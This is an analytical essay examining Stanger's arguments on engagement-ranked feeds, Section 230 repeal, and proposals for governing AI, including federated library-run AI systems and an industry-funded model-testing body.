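In early 2023 Twitter's ranking favored hostile posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Political tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the newest tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary). Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made users feel slightly worse about the other side.

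When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they would like to see more tweets of each kind, users rated the political tweets from the ranked feed lower than the newest political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. This complicates Stanger's contrast between consumers and citizens, because the ranked feed served people badly as consumers too, and part of the conflict is between what people react to and what they say they want.

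Giving people what they say they want creates a different problem, which is that they hear less from the other side. When the researchers re-sorted each user's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. People's interests as consumers and as citizens conflict here, since they may prefer not to hear from opponents whose arguments they need to know. When a user wanted several tweets equally, favoring the less hostile ones reduced hostility without shutting out the other side. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to work with, and a real platform has many more.

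These ratings measure how people felt just after reading a tweet. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested for an effect over a week. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to re-sort volunteers' feeds on X (formerly Twitter). An AI language model flagged posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. One group saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23 percent more than its own control group.

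Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling, which makes a modest result sound large. Given the margin of error, the first group's change could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees. It is also unclear how long the change lasted.

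The same experiment casts doubt on Stanger's commercial argument, that rage is profitable. Moving hostile posts down the feed did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If rage were as profitable as Stanger suggests, X should have lost more engagement from the change. However, ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes another browser-extension study in which toxic posts did raise engagement. The difference may depend on what counts as toxic. An effect too small to detect among a thousand volunteers could also be worth a lot of money to a large platform.

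A newer experiment found that X's ranking influenced people's political opinions without making them more hostile. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The study was completed by 4,965 people. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved toward conservative positions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than users who stayed on the chronological feed. Their feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

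Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after the ranking was gone. This may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect when it moved users to a chronological feed. The main result depends on about 1,200 people who were already using X's chronological feed, which only a minority of users chose, so it may not hold for typical users. Still, the findings support Stanger's broader concern that a company's ranking rules can influence public opinion, and they suggest that switching to a chronological feed does little to reverse that influence.

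Changing the ranking criteria may work better. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a two-month comparison of three feeds, covering roughly 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts by engagement and one was chronological. The third ranked the most prolific posters and likely toxic posts lower, and posts likely to start a constructive conversation higher. This third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. If that holds on a commercial platform, people would have to give up less as consumers than Stanger assumes, though a company would still need to know the effect on its ad revenue.

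These experiments do not test Stanger's further claim that engagement ranking makes lies spread. In *Ranking for Engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) present a mathematical model in which ranking by popularity can increase misinformation, but a model can only show that this is possible.

### One public square or many

Stanger's concern about the public square shifted from people being scattered across separate spaces to their being gathered in one. In the 2020 essay she wrote that "disparate virtual spaces are replacing the public square" and that this harmed democratic deliberation. In 2024 she told Congress that the internet had produced a single "national virtual public square, drowning out plural voices," with loud conformity at both political extremes and little room in the middle.

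Personalized feeds can reconcile the two descriptions. Millions of people use one company's platform under the same ranking rules, but each sees a different selection of posts, so they don't share a conversation. Stanger comes close to this idea in her testimony when she describes a "mysterious algorithm in the room" that sets the volume of each speaker's voice. A town councillor explaining the budget competes under the same formula as a national celebrity and may go unheard even by neighbors.

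Her hopes for smaller networks are harder to reconcile with the essay. In 2024 she welcomed Bluesky and Mastodon, which she thought would slow the spread of viral posts and help a more regional kind of social media to develop, with new demand for local news. But more networks would also mean more of the disparate spaces she deplored in 2020. She could answer that it matters how people are divided, since residents of one region disagree about politics but still have a reason to talk because they have common affairs to settle. Her ideal is a "fediverse," a collection of independent servers whose users can communicate with one another, so the smaller spaces would still be connected.

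However, a smaller network does not in itself make people gather by region, and people who choose their own network may choose like-minded company. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, which found that users tended to engage more with news that matched the dominant politics of their platform. Moving from one large platform to several small ones could therefore give each political camp its own platform, which is closer to what Stanger feared in 2020 than to what she hoped for in 2024.

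## From the essay's remedies to proposals for governing AI

The remedies in the 2020 essay are so general that a technology executive could endorse them all without changing anything. Stanger says that Silicon Valley will not protect human values without "public pressure and thoughtful regulation," but she names no law that Congress should pass. She wants scientists to bring practical ethics back into their work. Although politics has no place in research, she writes, scientists are also citizens, and they are well placed to judge what AI might do for people or to them. She wants everyone else to choose to be a citizen first. In her 2022 chapter on Zuboff, she is a little more specific, recommending data ownership, a right to be forgotten, liberal education and algorithmic transparency.

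Stanger distrusted one remedy, Facebook's Oversight Board. The company was setting up this panel of outsiders to hear appeals about posts and accounts. Stanger thought the board reflected a belief that companies could engineer substitutes for courts, and she replied that there are things "only government can do well."

She returned to the board in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square* (Stanger, 2024). Facebook had suspended Donald Trump's account after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension, but objected that Facebook's rules did not allow an "indefinite" one, and gave the company six months to publish clear rules. Facebook set a two-year ban in June and restored the account in early 2023. Stanger says Facebook never produced the rules or explained Trump's return. Both claims are overstated, since Facebook published a scale of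 penalties for public figures in June 2021 and a statement of its reasons in January 2023. Her distrust still has some basis, because the company has to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy, so Facebook decided for itself how much of that advice to take.

### Repealing Section 230

In February 2024 Stanger and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in Wired for repealing Section 230, and in April she made the same case to Congress. The law's central 26 words bar courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user falsely accuses a shopkeeper of selling stolen goods, the shopkeeper can sue the user but generally cannot sue the platform for hosting the accusation. He could sue a newspaper that printed the same accusation as a reader's letter. Another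 part of the law protects services that remove material they find objectionable.

In her testimony, Stanger describes this as a "blanket exemption" covering recommender systems, content moderation and search. But it has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property. In August 2024, a federal appeals court also allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting a choking "challenge" after the platform's software recommended a video of it to her. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

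Stanger expects repealing Section 230 to make companies more cautious about what they host and to slow the spread of viral posts. She also expects it to make courts work out how the First Amendment applies online, which she thinks the law has prevented. In the 2024 essay, she explains that the First Amendment stops the government, but not companies, from suppressing speech. Platforms have therefore become the gatekeepers of public debate without a publisher's liability or a government's constitutional limits.

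That describes the problem fairly, but repeal would not solve it. Stanger told Congress that after repeal, companies "need only uphold the First Amendment," but removing a liability shield would not require them to uphold it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms exercise First Amendment rights when they choose and arrange posts according to their own standards, though it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

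People also need a legal wrong to sue over. A town councillor falsely called a thief in a post might have a case. But nobody could sue over a post that called the town's budget a disgrace and drew hundreds of furious replies, and lawful posts like that account for much of the hostility Stanger wants to reduce.

### Why generative AI changed her mind

Stanger had been open to reforming Section 230. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a commission convened by the legal scholars Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone recommended keeping Section 230's liability protection only for companies that joined a self-regulatory agency, which a new federal agency would oversee. Stanger calls this "reasonable and thoughtful" for its time. She now thinks that generative AI can produce disinformation automatically and will create more harmful material than any new agency could handle. But if the volume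 would overwhelm an agency, it would probably overwhelm the courts too, because they work more slowly and decide one case at a time.

She also argues that good AI depends on repeal. She told Congress that a social network can make money from nonsense, but an AI model is only as good as its training data, and platforms that reward attention fill the internet with bad data. However, developers can filter what they collect, pay for better material and train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The rapid progress of AI since 2024 suggests that developers can build good models without waiting for public debate to improve.

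The commission had thought repeal would do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix, because it would favor large platforms, which can afford elaborate moderation. Stanger replies that small companies can now use AI to moderate. This would reduce their mistakes, but one expensive lawsuit over a mistake could still close a small company. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also fears that defamation suits could use up its money. Stanger is not convinced, because human editors with First Amendment rights write Wikipedia and its articles are not designed to go viral. But a false sentence in a biography can be defamatory however slowly it spreads, and her reply does not address the legal fees, which even a winning defendant has to pay.

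A writer at Techdirt, a technology blog, said the Wired essay might be the worst piece the site had seen on Section 230. He also disputed the familiar charge that Meta, Facebook's parent company, knew it was harming teenagers. He said Meta's researchers had looked at 24 categories, found cause for concern in one, and highlighted it so that the company could act.

Stanger's testimony contained the beginnings of a compromise. She called repeal simple, a matter of deleting 26 words, but also wanted it to protect platforms from "gotcha" lawsuits and to require reasonable efforts instead of perfection. Deleting words would do neither, so Congress would have to write a new law. In May 2024, two leaders of the House committee, one from each party, proposed a bill to end Section 230 on December 31, 2025. Stanger endorsed it, but in October she, Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister,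 called repeal alone "insufficient" in *Sunset and Renew*. They proposed to remove Section 230's protection from algorithmic amplification and keep it for what people post themselves.

This too is a reform, and a better proposal than repeal. Wikipedia would keep its protection because it does not rank articles for engagement. Legislators would still have to define amplification carefully, because a search engine also ranks what it shows, and so does a forum that moves popular answers to the top. That makes the definition harder than Lanier and colleagues suggest when they call it easy because companies openly sell engagement as a product.

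### Power-sharing liberalism

Stanger was also one of six authors of a broader plan, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, led by the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen. In it, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should steer AI toward human flourishing as well as guard against its risks. A version published in the journal *AI and Ethics* has a seventh author (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 preprint does not cite "Consumers vs. Citizens" or anything else by Stanger, so there is no textual evidence that it grew out of her contrast between consumers and citizens. It does come close to that contrast in one sentence, which argues that what consumers "want" may justify technologies with minimal risks but cannot be a sufficient guide to high-risk ones.

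The Roadmap applies Allen's theory of power-sharing liberalism. Many liberals give priority to negative liberties, which protect people from interference with their bodies, property, beliefs and speech. Allen gives equal priority to positive liberties, such as voting and running for office. She reasons that people flourish only if they direct their own lives, and that their lives are always subject to rules that other people help to make. They therefore need a share in making those rules, and enough economic security and power to use that share.

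Allen's argument fills a gap in Stanger's essay. Stanger relied on Arendt and the American founders to link participation to flourishing, whereas Allen starts from autonomy, which most liberals already value. But Allen's argument establishes only a right to participate, and Stanger also wants people to exercise it. Someone who has every opportunity to vote but prefers to go shopping has lost nothing on Allen's account, but on Stanger's has failed to be "a citizen first."

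Allen and colleagues divide the work of governing AI into six tasks:

1. Block or reduce harm from making and using AI.
2. Detect new capabilities as they emerge and keep them under human control.
3. Stop bad actors.
4. Steer AI toward public goods, partly through public research money.
5. Bring more people with technical and ethical training into government.
6. Strengthen the public's ability to direct its own institutions.

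Existing agencies would handle familiar harms such as discrimination. A new regulator would license laboratories whose models might have new capabilities, and the Energy Department would have its own computers so that officials could test models without depending on the companies. The authors would accept an industry-supported board to certify low-risk tools, provided the regulator audited it.

They also separate the risks of a system's capabilities from the risks of how people use it. If software that advises judges on bail learned from biased records, it may repeat the bias. Even if it were accurate, judges might come to rely on it so much that the public lost confidence in the courts. Officials could test the software for bias before judges used it, but they would have to watch the courts to notice a loss of confidence.

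The task of strengthening public control matters most to Stanger's argument, because moving decisions from companies to agencies helps citizens only if citizens can control the agencies. The Roadmap suggests measures such as ranked-choice voting, nonpartisan primaries and civic education. These would take years, and most have little to do with AI. The plan also depended heavily on the White House. It built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

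### The East India Company and the public library

Stanger sounds more alarmed in her later writing. In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she compared technology companies to the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and came to tax and govern much of India. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of *AI Raj* (2025), she extended the comparison to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, because it had entered American public life so quickly. She warned of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns."

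A year earlier, in the 2024 First Amendment essay, she had used the same company to make the opposite point. She argued that today's technology firms are unlike their imperial predecessors because they are multinational, while the East India Company "was an extension of the British state." The comparison works best as a warning that a private business can gradually take over public functions. It is less helpful as a guide to what to do next, because Indians still had no say in who ruled them after the British government took over from the company in 1858.

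Stanger has been developing these ideas into a book for Yale University Press, *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2027), which a German bookseller lists for publication around June 8, 2027. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Science and Democracy Lecture* (2025) page, which announces a talk on the book's argument, describes "a constitutional crisis, not merely a regulatory vacuum."

Her most detailed proposal appeared in the *Bulletin* on September 7, 2026. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that the same few companies train AI models, own the machines that run them and change the terms of use whenever they like. She wants a system that makes four promises:

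- **Tiering:** People would have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that could help make a pathogen. Everything else would stay open.
- **Privacy:** Operators would prove what software they were running without being able to read what users did with it.
- **Federation:** Local organizations would run their own systems and connect them through open standards, so that no company controlled the whole.
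- **Portability:** Users could take their history to another provider, as they can take a phone number to another carrier.

Stanger's example of the privacy promise is Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Before an iPhone sends data to one of Apple's AI servers, it checks that the server is running software Apple has opened to outside inspection. Researchers can test this promise, which makes it stronger than the "corporate guarantee" that worried her in 2020, though Apple could still withdraw the service. Tiering is less settled, because somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and the article does not identify who.

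Stanger overstates the lack of portability when she writes that a user's accumulated history "cannot be moved to a rival provider." OpenAI has let people download their ChatGPT conversations since 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to import memories from other companies' assistants. But people have no right to a complete transfer that the new provider must accept. Her comparison with phone numbers is apt here, because American carriers let customers keep their numbers only after Congress required it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the same law that contained Section 230.

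### AI in the library

Federation would depend on what Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green call a Kami, a small AI system that serves one community and is accountable to it. The name comes from the local spirits of Japanese folk belief. Stanger imagines a county historical society with a Kami that draws on a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident looking for her grandmother's farm would get answers that cite the box and folder. If she spotted a misdated photograph, her correction would go into the archive. The system would have limited computing power and shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger had told Congress that Section 230 should also have had an expiry date.

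Stanger argues that public libraries would be natural hosts because people trust them, local boards govern them and they already share catalogs without a company in charge. She once thought universities should lead, but they now depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. The same worry applies to her plan, because she hopes philanthropy will pay for its first stage, and much American philanthropy comes from technology fortunes. The Roadmap's funders included Microsoft and organizations created by the founders of eBay and Hewlett-Packard.

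That first stage would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years for 100 to 150 institutions, or roughly $10 million each. A full federal program would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Stanger points out that the yearly cost is only about 2 percent of what the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026. This comparison makes the plan look cheaper than it is, since the program would cost about as much as running all the country's public libraries does now. The libraries would probably have to start from models that companies had trained, so the libraries would control how the AI was used locally but not how it was made.

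Stanger says that these practices "already run at state scale in Taiwan," but her evidence concerns public consultation. In 2024, after a wave of investment scams that used faked videos, Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message and brought together a representative group of 447 citizens online. Nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had passed a law on fraudulent ads and deepfakes. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency, which Stanger had recommended in 2022, fell by 27.5 percentage points once people had weighed the tradeoffs. The consultation is good evidence that ordinary citizens can think through technology policy and change their minds. It offers little evidence about whether libraries could run AI systems, and it worked because an elected government was ready to act on the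 result.

She also repeats Tang's figure that trust in Taiwan's government rose from about 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent in 2020. Taiwan changed its ruling party in between and was handling the pandemic unusually well in 2020, so digital consultation can explain only part of the rise. Her American example is Warren County, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 people, about 5 percent of the population, used the same software as Taiwan to propose and vote on ideas for the county's next 25 years.

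### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement. By Stanger's account, companies would submit new models to a standards body, which would test them for cyber, biological and deception risks. Eventually, models would have to pass these tests before release in the United States. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers pay for and run much of their own supervision.

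Stanger thinks this would fail, though she prefers it to the government's current approach, a voluntary review of new models under classified criteria. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a precedent. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote Facebook's speech rules without warning the board. She concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

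FINRA is a poor match for that precedent. Most brokers who deal with the public must join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. No single firm can ignore it or shut it down. Industry fees also let it hire specialists without waiting for Congress to provide funding. The small number of leading AI companies is a better reason for doubt. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Each would have far more influence over a body it helped fund, so strong public oversight would matter even more than it does for brokers.

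Stanger also objects that a model could pass every test while its users still had no way to leave it and no say in how it is run. That is true, but it is a reason to want more than testing. A country could have both a testing body and a network of libraries. The libraries could give a town control over its own archive, which a testing body could not do, but they could not check whether a new model would help someone build a weapon.

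### Leaving and taking part

Stanger singles out portability among her promises because she thinks it turns the others into rights. "A person who can leave is a citizen," she writes, and a person who cannot is "a subject." This is surprising after "Consumers vs. Citizens," since leaving is what dissatisfied customers do. The citizen of the 2020 essay holds rights and takes part in self-government, and someone too poor or too attached to her home to emigrate is no less a citizen for staying.

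The economist Albert Hirschman described the difference in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a company or a country can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. He associated exit with markets and voice with politics, and he saw that exit can weaken voice. When trucks began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the railways did not improve, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks. Portability could have the same effect on AI companies. The users who cared most about how a company behaved would leave first, and those who remained would complain less.

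Hirschman also thought that people bargain better when they can credibly threaten to leave, which is the best argument for Stanger's promise. A company has little reason to listen to a user who would lose years of work by leaving. In the article, Stanger complains that users have "no exit and no voice," and she asks for both. But the voice in her plan comes from federation. A resident who helps decide whether her library should keep its AI for another three years is acting as a citizen in the sense of the 2020 essay, even if she has no other library to go to.
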